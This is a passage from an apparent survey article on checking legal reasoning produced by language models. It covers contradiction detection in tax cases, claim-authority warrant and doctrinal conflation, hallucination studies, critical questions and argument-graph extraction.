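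| Model | Correct on original cases (within 10%) | Abstained: missing fact | Abstained: contradiction | Gave the original answer despite contradiction | Reported contradiction when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
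| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The four models that were accurate on the original cases usually calculated an answer despite a contradiction in the facts, but they reported at least three quarters of the same contradictions when asked only to check for them. (The other two models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which may explain their poor arithmetic.) Withholding the answer whenever the check found a contradiction raised abstention to between 70.7 and 83.0 percent and lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 points. When using a model on a client's file, a separate request to look for conflicting facts takes little effort and seems worthwhile.

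The same check was useless for finding missing facts. The models flagged something as missing 80 percent of the time on the original cases, even though those cases have known correct answers. For example, they flagged that the case didn't give the taxpayer's age or mention blindness, both of which can affect the tax. A strict reader can fairly demand those facts, but the correct answers evidently don't depend on them.

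Some of the contradictions were also not strict. The models detected 95 to 97 percent of the conflicts over filing status (excluding the two inaccurate models), but only 30 to 59 percent of the conflicts between having a child and having no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only after meeting tests of age, residence and support, so both statements can be true, and the inference from having a child to having a dependent is defeasible.

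### Which assumptions should a checker allow?

Formal argumentation can represent such an inference directly. In the customer list example, premise A could become the defeasible rule that a party normally discloses information for a purpose stated in the agreement. The argument for H then stands until someone attacks it. If the email about the side project turns up, it defeats the rule for that data and leaves the rest of the argument intact.

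In the deductive version, the solver flags a gap if A is left out, even if nobody would dispute the point. If A is included as an axiom, the conclusion is certain, but adding the email makes the premises contradictory, and contradictory premises entail everything. Someone would have to notice the conflict and rewrite A. The defeasible version needs no rewriting, but its verdict doesn't show whether anyone has examined the presumption.

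Wang and Gilpin want the checker to add no assumptions of its own and to refer each gap to a lawyer. Their system would search for the smallest set of extra axioms that settles the question, and the lawyer would then judge whether contract law or the context supplies them. For the customer list, the lawyer would have to say whether the agreement states every purpose of disclosure, which is much easier than reviewing the whole analysis. Wang and Gilpin report no trial with lawyers. The search also needs some restriction, because the weakest axiom that closes any gap is "if P, then H", and asking a lawyer about that repeats the original question.

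Other systems fill the gaps themselves. The method in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) adds common-sense statements, consistent with the premises, until the query or its negation follows. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), a solver identifies the missing links and a language model judges whether they are reasonable.

There is a good legal argument for allowing unstated assumptions, since no contract states everything. Wang and colleagues themselves note that people understand contractual duties to exclude illegal conduct even when the contract doesn't say so. A checker that flagged every such omission would flag almost every clause, and its users would soon ignore the flags.

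However, consistency alone is too weak a test for an assumption. Premise A is consistent with the purpose clause, but so is the assumption that the recipient may use the list for an unstated purpose, which makes H false. A system that accepted any consistent assumption could therefore reach either answer. Having a language model judge which assumptions are reasonable is not much safer, since these models' most common error with a plain prompt was to accept an inference that the text didn't support.

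The checker's strictness should depend on what the reader can do about a gap. Someone drafting an agreement can close it by adding a few words, so even a pedantic flag may be useful. Someone advising on a signed agreement can't change the text and needs to know which assumptions the other side could plausibly contest. A solver can list the assumptions but has no basis for ranking them.

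## Real authority cited for the wrong rule

A solver can test whether a conclusion follows from a clause, but someone has to choose the clause first. Outside contracts, the writer has a wider choice and must find an authority (a statute, court rule or decision) that supports the claim. A real authority on the right subject may still not support it.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One possible answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists, deals with civil appeals and sets a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong.

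In the example, the court entered judgment on May 1, 2026. The 30-day period would run out around the end of May and the 60-day period around the end of June. A litigant who got the wrong answer in mid-June might give up an appeal that was still open.

This is doctrinal conflation, because the answer treats two deadlines as one. It is also a missing defeater, because the answer never mentions the agency's involvement, which defeats the 30-day rule. Someone who looked up the cited rule would find the 30-day limit there and might see nothing wrong.

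### Claim, authority and context

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose to judge such answers by a relation W(c, a, k), which they call claim-authority warrant. Here c is a claim, a is the authority offered for it (or a note that there is none), and k is the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the type of user. The relation holds if the authority meets five conditions:

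1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

The 30-day answer fails the third condition and therefore the second, because a rule that doesn't apply to this litigant can't support a claim about the litigant's deadline. The same claim and rule would have passed if the opponent had been a private company. Only k differs between the two cases, so a checker that reads the claim and its citation without the facts can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

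Taranukhin and Shwartz apply the test only to consequential claims, meaning those whose truth could affect what the user does, such as claims about deadlines, rights or the choice of court. For each claim, a grader records how the authority relates to it.

| Support label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the facts meet its conditions |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source through a definition, cross-reference or exception |
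| Partial support | The source supports a narrower claim, or only one element of this one |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim |
| No address | The source discusses the topic but not the claim |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of its jurisdiction, date, court, procedural stage or status |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or no source controls the question |

The 30-day answer gets "partial support" because the rule supports 30 days for ordinary civil appeals, but another grader might reasonably choose "out of scope". Taranukhin and Shwartz expect graders to agree more readily on whether a source exists than on some kinds of support.

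### Which failures are conflation

They list eight ways in which a legal answer can go wrong. The table also gives the fault that each one usually involves.

| Failure | Example | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An invented case or quotation | Fabrication |
| Attribution | A real source cited for something it does not support | Unsupported inference, or conflation if the source states a neighbouring rule |
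| Authority status | A dissent or a trial ruling presented as controlling law | Conflation of two kinds of authority |
| Jurisdiction | A California trial order presented as controlling in British Columbia | Conflation of two legal systems |
| Temporality | A constitutional test that the Supreme Court has overruled | Conflation of old and current law |
| Procedural posture | An answer that ignores the stage of the case or the burden of proof | Conflation or a missing defeater |
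| False-premise compliance | An explanation of a dissent that the judge never wrote | Fabrication |
| Epistemic overreach | A firm deadline when the jurisdiction is unknown | Unsupported inference |

One mistake about an authority's status is to confuse a court's holding with its dicta. The holding is the ruling that decides the case, and lower courts generally have to follow it. Dicta are remarks that the court did not need for its decision, and they bind nobody. Both appear in the same judgment, so an accurate quotation with the correct page number can still present one as the other.

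Conflation can also concern the effect of a rule. In one example, an appeal from a bankruptcy court was late under Bankruptcy Rule 8002, and the user asks whether the deadline is jurisdictional, which would mean the court has no power to hear a late appeal. The faulty answer is that a late appeal is jurisdictionally barred because the rule sets a deadline. But not every deadline is jurisdictional. Whether this one is depends on the governing statute and on decisions of the regional appeals court, not on the rule's text alone.

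### A pilot with hand-written answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six questions. For each question, they wrote three answers themselves: one that applied the default rule, one that refused to help, and one that gave only what the authority supported and asked for any missing facts. From these 18 answers, they extracted 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. The table counts the labels they gave to whole answers.

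| Type of answer | Source exists | On topic | Warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The only default answer that passed was the 30-day rule for someone who had lost to a private company. The refusals passed on warrant because they contained almost no claims, so a separate score measures whether the response suited the question.

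The pilot tested the labels, not a deployed system. Taranukhin and Shwartz picked questions that a default rule would get wrong, wrote the wrong answers and then graded them, so the gap between the columns was built into the design. The existence label is also easy to pass. One default answer passes because it names no fabricated source, even though it explains why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she in fact joined the majority. A stricter check would have included looking for the dissent.

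They concede that their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed the assessment of real systems, and they suggest testing this next with 20 to 50 questions.

### Giving each rule its own record

A formal model can catch the appeal error if the encoder gives each rule its own conditions. Three arguments are enough:

- Argument X: the deadline is 30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A).
- Argument Y: a federal agency is a party, so Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does not set the deadline.
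- Argument Z: a federal agency is a party, so the deadline is 60 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(B).

Y undercuts X. X and Z attack each other because their conclusions contradict. Nothing attacks Y, so F(∅) = {Y}. Y attacks X, Z's only attacker, so F({Y}) = {Y, Z}. This is the grounded extension, and it excludes X, the 30-day argument. If the opponent is a private company, the facts don't meet the condition for Y and Z, so the program can't build either, and the grounded extension is {X}.

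The answer under test contains only X. Here the program builds Y, the defeater that the answer left out, from the legal conditions encoded in its rule base and the facts of the case.

A program needs more than a rule's conditions to detect other kinds of conflation. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording each source's type, institutional rank, binding force, effective dates, later treatment by other courts, and role in the reasoning. A program could compare these fields with how an answer uses the source. The fields are similar to a factor hierarchy, which records the issue each factor bears on.

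| What the answer conflates | Field that exposes it | What the program would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules | Conditions | The facts do not meet the conditions of the cited rule |
| Two jurisdictions | Jurisdiction | The source comes from a different legal system |
| Old and current law | Dates of effect, later treatment | The rule was not in force on the relevant date |
| Persuasive and binding authority | Rank, binding force | The answer presents the source as binding on a court that it does not bind |
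| Dicta and holding | Role in the reasoning | The answer presents a side remark as the court's ruling |

Dates are probably the easiest to check. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) sorts models' errors by whether they applied a civil code instead of the law it had replaced, or the old law instead of the code. A program could find both errors by comparing the relevant date with the period in which each law was in force.

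Rank is harder, because the program has to identify how much force the answer gives the source. "The court held" and "one court has suggested" give the same decision different force, and an extraction step would have to distinguish them. Parties often dispute whether a statement is holding or dicta, so a record that labels it as one or the other may settle a question they are arguing about.

A checker that flagged every non-binding source would also flag a lot of good advocacy, because lawyers may argue that a court should extend a rule or follow a dissent. Taranukhin and Shwartz count such an argument as warranted if it states the current law accurately, presents the change as a proposal and discloses contrary authority.

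As with the time limits for land and goods, these checks miss an argument's confusion of two rules if the encoding confuses them too. For example, both might apply a single 30-day deadline to all federal civil appeals. Similarly, a single label for all "case law" would hide the difference between a trial court and an appeals court. The risk is greater if one language model writes both the argument and the encoding, since it may make the same mistake in each.

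One way to find merged rules is to change a single fact and run the program again. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest such near-miss pairs for testing language models, and they would work just as well on an encoding. If the program gives 30 days whether the opponent is a company or a federal agency, either the difference is legally irrelevant or the encoder has merged two rules. But no one will think to try that pair unless they already suspect that the type of opponent might matter.

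### Invented sources and misapplied ones

Figures for "legal hallucination" often combine invented sources with real ones that don't support the claim, and some include only invented sources. Doctrinal conflation can occur only when the source is real but doesn't support the claim.

Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, made an early attempt to separate the types. They gave models the beginning of an American judicial opinion and passages from the cases it later cited, asked for the next paragraph, and compared it with the judge's own. They called every difference a gap rather than an error, because many are harmless. For example, a judge may cite three cases in a row for one point, while the model discusses each in turn. Other gaps are errors, including claims that the cited case does not support.

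Their taxonomy had no category for confusing two doctrines. They labelled only 40 examples, in broad categories, because legal experts are expensive. A detector based on a language model reached 80 percent precision at best and 67 percent F1, a score that also accounts for the gaps it missed. It found hallucinations in about 80 percent of the paragraphs by GPT-4o and Llama 3, but that figure includes repetition and badly formatted citations.

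*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial legal research tools and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. That definition covers the 30-day answer, but the combined hallucination rate doesn't show how many errors were of that kind.

The largest count by a legally trained person comes from Japan. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write 189 answers to 21 essay questions from the exam. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent and found that 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9 percent) were hallucinated, as were 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8 percent).

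A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted the original. An answer that quoted a real article correctly but applied it to the wrong issue would have had no hallucinations, so these rates do not measure misapplied doctrine.

Law professors also graded the answers, and their comments give some idea of the second problem. The models had the question alone, the question with sample answers to other questions, or the question with those sample answers and the relevant statutes.

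| What the model had | False mentions: o3 | False mentions: GPT-4o | False mentions: Claude 3 Opus | Graders' comments noting weak application to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.7% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 13 of 36 |
| Sample answers added | 30.8% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 10 of 32 |
| Statutes added too | 22.8% | 10.2% | 5.1% | 10 of 36 |

Adding the statutes substantially reduced false mentions for two of the models, but complaints about applying the law to the facts hardly changed. This suggests that providing the statutes does more to prevent invented sources than misapplied ones. However, only one person checked the citations, one expert graded each subject, and weak application includes many faults besides conflation. The models are also old, and o3 alone produced 80 percent of the false mentions.

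Hallucination rates for newer models look much lower, at least for American law. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports on a check of more than 8,000 citations produced by eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57 percent of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier versions.

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for false citations since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". A brief that cited Rule 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day limit could arguably meet that requirement and still get the client's deadline wrong.

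### How often models rely on the wrong doctrine

The closest thing to a rate for this error comes from *BenGER*, a German study by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) that tested 12 systems on 581 published exam cases. Of 6,959 answers, 541 (7.8 percent) had the proper structure but argued from the wrong legal provisions, a failure called wrong-norm framing. The rate was 3.3 percent for the leading commercial models and 11.0 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

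Those 541 answers were ones that a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, had scored well on method but poorly on legal grounding and doctrinal knowledge. Nobody read them to identify the doctrines the models had confused, so they may include answers that simply omitted the right provision. The judge's scores for machine-written answers correlated moderately with those of human graders (0.64), on a sample of only 15. Still, the pattern fits the worry about fluent prose, since these answers had the form examiners look for.

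Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, use labels that match conflation more closely. They tested 18 configurations of legal agents, which are models that can search for law and call other tools, on 3,414 questions of Chinese law. Four of their 27 error types are forms of conflation:

- In conceptual confusion, the model takes one legal concept for another, such as a guarantee of someone's debt for taking the debt over.
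- In citation-content misapplication, it applies a real source wrongly. An example is citing an article of the Civil Code on joint marital property as the rule for joint marital debts.
- In a hierarchy error, it confuses the rank of two sources, for instance by letting a local regulation override a statute.
- In doctrinal position confusion, it mixes competing views, such as describing the same contract first as not yet formed and then as void.

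The last two often occurred together. Zhou and colleagues measure this with lift, the share of runs that contain both errors divided by the share expected if the errors were independent:

Lift(s, t) = P(s, t) / (P(s) × P(t))

Hierarchy errors and doctrinal position confusion had a lift of 7.07, the strongest link between errors from different groups. A reader who finds that a model has misjudged a source's rank therefore has reason to check whether it has also mixed up two legal positions. Lift doesn't measure how common either error is, though, and two rare errors can have a very high lift.

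Every configuration made one or more substantive legal errors in at least 87.5 percent of its runs. Even when the final answer to an objective question was correct, the reasoning contained such an error 68 percent of the time on average. These figures include invented facts, wrong deadlines and other errors besides conflation. Zhou and colleagues also kept a closed-ended question only if six other models got it wrong in every attempt, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary legal questions.

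Lawyers' scores provide weaker evidence. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 28 models and model settings argue for or against rulings in real Chinese cases. An automatic grader gave average scores of 66.9 out of 100 for citation relevance and 72.6 for argument validity. Two lawyers who graded a small sample also scored citations about five points lower than arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Irrelevant, outdated or overly broad citations could all lower the relevance score, and only some of these involve conflation.

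Other reviews report the problem without counting how often it occurs. In 200 low-scoring answers about Chinese law, *PLawBench* (2026) found models mixing old and new laws and failing to distinguish general provisions from special ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* reports that models tested on the Polish appeal board exam sometimes applied valid provisions to irrelevant points.

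None of these studies measured whether a formal argumentation system can detect conflation. The nearest evidence on detection comes from *Legal Hallucination*, in which the best language model agent with search tools reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched case names but struggled with page references, misquotations and misrepresented content. The agent also found citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models were in use.

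A formal checker would probably have the same difficulty with misrepresented content. Four of the five conditions for warrant depend largely on facts about the source that someone can record in advance: whether it exists, where and to whom it applies, whether it is in force, and what rank it has. The fifth, whether the source supports the claim, depends on the wording of both, so a person or a language model still has to read them. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that fully annotating a question takes an expert 30 to 60 minutes, even with a narrow set of sources. A lawyer checking a single memo could get much of the benefit by opening each cited rule and reading the provisions next to it. In the appeal example, the 60-day rule is in the next subparagraph.

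## Critical questions as a source of missing objections

Reading the provisions next to a cited rule will turn up some defeaters, but others appear elsewhere. For example, the text of a precedent won't show that a later decision overruled it. Critical questions prompt a reader to look for such defeaters. They depend only on the type of argument, so nobody has to encode the law first.

### Schemes and their questions

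An argument scheme is a recurring pattern of reasoning, such as argument from expert opinion, from precedent or from an established rule. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued dozens of schemes, along with critical questions for testing each one. For expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, whether other experts agree and whether the person may be biased. Godden and Walton (2007) describe the standard account, in which a successful use of a scheme creates a presumption and shifts the burden of proof to anyone who objects.

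Gordon and Walton (2009), in *Legal Reasoning with Argumentation Schemes*, turned several schemes into programs for the Carneades system. Their questions for an argument from a legal rule include whether the rule is valid, whether an exception applies, whether another rule excludes it, and whether a rule with higher priority leads to the opposite conclusion. The question about priority could have exposed the wrong appeal deadline in the previous section by giving the reader a reason to look for a conflicting rule, even though it doesn't mention the 60-day rule.

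Carneades attaches each critical question to the argument as either an exception ("unless") or an assumption ("assuming"). The challenger has to produce evidence for an exception, while the person making the argument has to support an assumption. Gordon and Walton regard the choice between them as a matter of policy. If a checker treats "the case has been overruled" as an exception, it accepts a precedent until someone produces the overruling decision, so a memo passes if nobody has looked for one. A lawyer relying on the memo should treat the precedent's validity as an assumption that the memo must support.

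### An argument from precedent

Walton (2010) argues in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy* that arguments from precedent rest on analogy. They therefore face the usual questions about relevant differences and contrary cases. A legal precedent also raises the questions of whether it is still good law and whether the point it is cited for was part of the holding.

Gordon and Walton give an example from family law. The issue is whether supporting a relative would cause undue hardship, and there are three precedents.

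| Case | Never had a parent-child relationship | Support expected to be short | Irreparable harm to the family | Undue hardship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Schmidt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bauer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

Suppose a memo relies on Müller alone. Its argument, M, is that the court found undue hardship where there had never been a parent-child relationship, so the court should do the same here. The first two answers below are hypothetical, and the other two come from the table of cases.

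| Critical question | Unfavourable answer | What the answer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case still good law? | A higher court has overruled Müller | The premise that Müller is a valid precedent |
| Was the point part of the holding? | The court mentioned the relationship only in passing | The premise that Müller decided this point |
| Is there a relevant difference? | Support would be short here, unlike in Müller | The step from Müller to the current case |
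| Is there a contrary precedent? | Schmidt is closer to the current case and went the other way | The step from Müller to the current case |

In ASPIC+ terms, the first two answers undermine a premise and the last two undercut the inference. Let S be the objection based on Schmidt. S attacks M and nothing attacks S, so the grounded extension is {S} and the memo's argument fails. But S also relies on a precedent, so the reviewer should ask whether there is a precedent contrary to Schmidt. Bauer is one, and it shares all three facts with the current case. It also answers the objection about short support, since support was expected to be short there too. Let B be the reply to S based on Bauer. Now F(∅) = {B} and F({B}) = {M, B}, so M is acceptable again, and a reviewer who stopped at Schmidt would have wrongly rejected it.

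If Müller has been overruled, that objection (O) attacks M, and no argument attacks O. The grounded extension is then {O, B}, which excludes M. The claimant may still win by citing Bauer directly, which the memo should have done anyway because Bauer is the closest case.

The first two questions can also expose doctrinal conflation, since they test whether the memo has confused old law with current law or dicta with a holding. But a reviewer who misidentifies the scheme may never ask them. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) calls identifying the correct scheme important but problematic. For example, "under Müller, the lack of a parent-child relationship makes support an undue hardship" could be an argument from precedent or from an established rule, and the questions for rules don't cover dicta. Stevens (2016) proposes that judges interpret an analogy with a precedent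 charitably before testing it with critical questions, an order that would also suit reviewers.

### The 2025 benchmark

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, tested whether language models can write critical questions for a given text. They used 220 passages from real debates, on subjects such as the 2016 American presidential election and airline policy. For each passage they collected about 22 questions, some based on Walton's templates and some written by Llama-3-70B. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

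- Useful (60.9 percent): the answer could challenge an argument in the text.
- Unhelpful (23.2 percent): the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- Invalid (15.9 percent): the question can't challenge the text, for example because it is off topic, too general or based on faulty reasoning.

A question was also invalid if it introduced concepts not in the text. This keeps out fabricated details, but it is a poor rule for finding missing defeaters, because they are absent from the text. If a memo on the car contract never mentioned the buyer's age, the question "Was the buyer a minor?" could count as invalid.

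Each model wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages and earned a third of a point for every useful one. An automatic scorer matched each new question to a labelled question that asked for the same information and copied its label. Questions without a match earned nothing. The table gives scores from the most reliable scorer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average over three scorers.

| Model | Useful questions: Claude as scorer | Useful questions: average of three scorers |
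|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.3% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.2% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 48.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 36.2% | 41.8% |

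Each run had only 102 questions, so one question changes a score by about one percentage point, and the ranking of the leading models means little. The scores probably understate performance somewhat because some useful questions had no match. All eleven models are also old.

About half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. A reviewer can ask that about any claim without a model's help.

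### Generating questions and choosing among them

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the ArgMining 2025 workshop in which thirteen teams generated critical questions about the same test passages. People labelled any questions that the automatic scorer couldn't match. The winning team scored 67.6 percent, and the better of two baselines scored 52.9 percent.

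Favero, Frases and colleagues' *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning system. One model, the Questioner, wrote eight questions, four with the passage's argument schemes in the prompt and four without. A second model, the Judge, picked the best three. The winning entry used GPT-4o in both roles, although the paper presents the system as a pair of small open models. By automatic scoring alone, the GPT-4o entry got 50.0 percent on the test passages and the small-model entry got 36.3 percent.

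In development tests with small models, schemes helped only when combined with free generation. The share of useful questions was 57.7 percent without schemes, 56.5 percent with them, and 62.4 percent when the Judge could choose from both sets.

On the development passages, the eight candidate questions nearly always included three useful ones, but the Judge often failed to pick them. Picking three at random gave 55.9 percent useful questions, and the Judge raised this to only 59.3 percent. A perfect selector with access to the labels would have reached 93.5 percent.

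*TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025* by Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2025) reports a similar problem. The best classifier labeled 84 percent of the generated questions useful, but among those that the official evaluation covered, only 44.4 percent were useful. Having models debate or vote on the questions didn't improve the result.

### False alarms on sound arguments

There seem to be no published scores on this benchmark for the leading models of late 2026. But related work suggests that programs can recognise a scheme without judging whether an argument holds up against the scheme's critical questions. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, studied classifiers that flag fallacies. They had a model write sound counterparts to fallacious arguments, keeping the topic and scheme the same. For example, if a fallacious climate argument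 cited a talk-show host, its sound counterpart would cite a climatologist.

One classifier flagged 16.6 percent of the non-fallacious texts in an existing benchmark as fallacious, but 58.9 percent of these sound arguments. It was a small model trained for the task, but three language models without such training showed the same pattern. The tests didn't include legal arguments. If the pattern holds for those too, a checker might flag a memo for relying on a precedent even when the memo has already dealt with every question about it.

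### Questions from simulated judges

The closest test on legal material is *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in which models played US Supreme Court justices questioning a lawyer. The models wrote their questions without argument schemes. For 30 sections of real hearings from 2024, each of eight simulators responded to the lawyer's opening statement three times in the role of each of the nine justices. A language model then compared the questions with the issues raised in the real hearing.

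Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the issues, but even the best fully covered only 41 percent. Some issues may have come up in court only because of what the lawyer said later, so no simulator could have covered everything. The measure doesn't penalize irrelevant questions, so a simulator could score well by asking about everything, and a lawyer would have to sort through the questions.

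Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues also planted errors in the lawyers' statements. The best models challenged more than 80 percent of the errors in seven of ten categories, including confusing sufficient with necessary conditions, which is a form of unsupported inference. All the models had trouble with misused numbers and samples. When a lawyer argued for the opposing side, the models objected less than 10 percent of the time. Letting two of the models search the case documents improved their detection of errors about the law, which suggests that good questions depend partly on access to the legal material. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

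### From a question to an answer

The question "Has a court overruled Müller?" doesn't attack anything until someone finds the answer. Gordon and Walton describe the search for further arguments as an open-ended problem, and a list of critical questions doesn't change that. Even if a memo answers every question on the list, the list may not cover every defeater.

The questions are also general. For the car contract, the rule scheme prompts the reader to ask whether an exception applies, but the reader still has to know or look up the infancy defence. An encoded rule would include that exception. The two methods therefore work well together, with the reader using the encoded list where one exists and critical questions elsewhere.

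Having the model answer the critical questions would save the reviewer time, but a fluent answer can be wrong. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) put critical questions to nine models about their reasoning on 200 moral dilemmas. Judge models scored the answers well above the minimum on every measure. The judges could penalise contradictions and false premises, but they had no agreed answers to the dilemmas to check against. The question of whether a court has overruled Müller has a definite answer, so the reviewer should ask for a source and open it.

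Counting the critical questions an argument answers can't replace reading the answers. *TRACE* (2026) bases part of an argument's score on the share of applicable critical questions it answers. A memo that answered three of the four questions about Müller would get 75 percent on that component, even if the omitted question was whether Müller was still good law.

Asking four critical questions about each of twenty precedents makes eighty questions, before a model adds any of its own. Gordon and Walton warn that critical questions can greatly enlarge a program's search and recommend letting users control which kinds it asks, perhaps issue by issue. A lawyer working by hand could also choose which kinds to ask. Checking whether a case is still good law takes little time with a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each decision, so it makes sense to check every precedent. Looking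 for relevant differences means reading the cases, so a lawyer with limited time could limit this to the precedents on which the conclusion depends.

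## Turning legal prose into an argument graph and checking the graph

A lawyer can check a memo directly by using critical questions, but a program that computes which arguments survive needs an argument graph. Its nodes are the memo's claims and reasons, and its links are support and attack. Automatically extracting such graphs from text is called argument mining. A misreading at this stage affects everything a formal method computes afterwards.

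### From sentences to a graph

Suppose a memo about the car contract reads: "The buyer signed the contract, so the buyer owes the price. The buyer was seventeen at the time and now refuses to be bound. However, after turning eighteen and before refusing, the buyer promised to go ahead." An extractor has four jobs:

1. Split the text into statements and identify the main conclusion, which here is that the buyer owes the price.
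2. Link the statements that bear on one another.
3. Label each link. The signature supports the debt, the buyer's age attacks the argument from the signature, and the later promise attacks the argument from age.
4. Add premises that the memo leaves unstated, such as that a promise of this kind ratifies the contract.

The word "however" marks the second attack, but nothing in the wording marks the first. To label the first correctly, the extractor needs background knowledge that minors can withdraw from contracts.

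### Premises and proof standards in Carneades

Some systems extract a richer structure than support and attack, often that of Carneades, which attaches critical questions to arguments as exceptions or assumptions. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) defines an argument as a conclusion, a set of premises and a direction, for or against. In one of its examples, there is a contract because there is an agreement, unless one of the parties is a minor. The agreement is an ordinary premise, which always needs support, and a party being a minor is an exception.

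Whether a premise holds depends on its type and on what has happened to the statement in the debate so far.

| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, but not challenged | Holds if acceptable | Holds | Holds unless acceptable |
| Questioned | Holds if acceptable | Holds if acceptable | Holds unless acceptable |
| Accepted | Holds | Holds | Fails |
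| Rejected | Fails | Fails | Holds |

An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. A statement is acceptable if it meets its proof standard, and the model defines three:

- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- Best argument: some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
- Dialectical validity: there is a defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

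Gordon and colleagues use a murder case to show why the choice of standard matters, though they don't claim that these standards match the ones courts use. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant, and another that the defendant had time to run away. Neither argument has priority over the other. In a civil case, the defendant has to prove self-defence, so the best-argument standard applies and the claim fails. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to disprove self-defence, so the claim stands unless the argument against it has priority. The same graph therefore gives opposite results in the two courts. An extractor can't find the right standard in the testimony, because it comes from the law of procedure.

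### A creator and a reviewer

*CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, June 2026) describes a system that produces Carneades graphs. One model, the Creator, drafts a graph, and a second, the Reviewer, either accepts it or returns it with comments, for up to five rounds. On 402 persuasive essays, the Reviewer accepted 34.6 percent of the first drafts and had accepted 91.3 percent by the end.

Both roles used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these rates measure how often the model approved its own work, including drafts it had revised to meet its own objections, and not how many graphs were right. No large collection of essays has correct Carneades labels, and the human check covered only ten essays. Bąba and Chudziak compared the first and final versions for each essay and found the final one better every time, though they also found some of the Reviewer's objections debatable or too strict.

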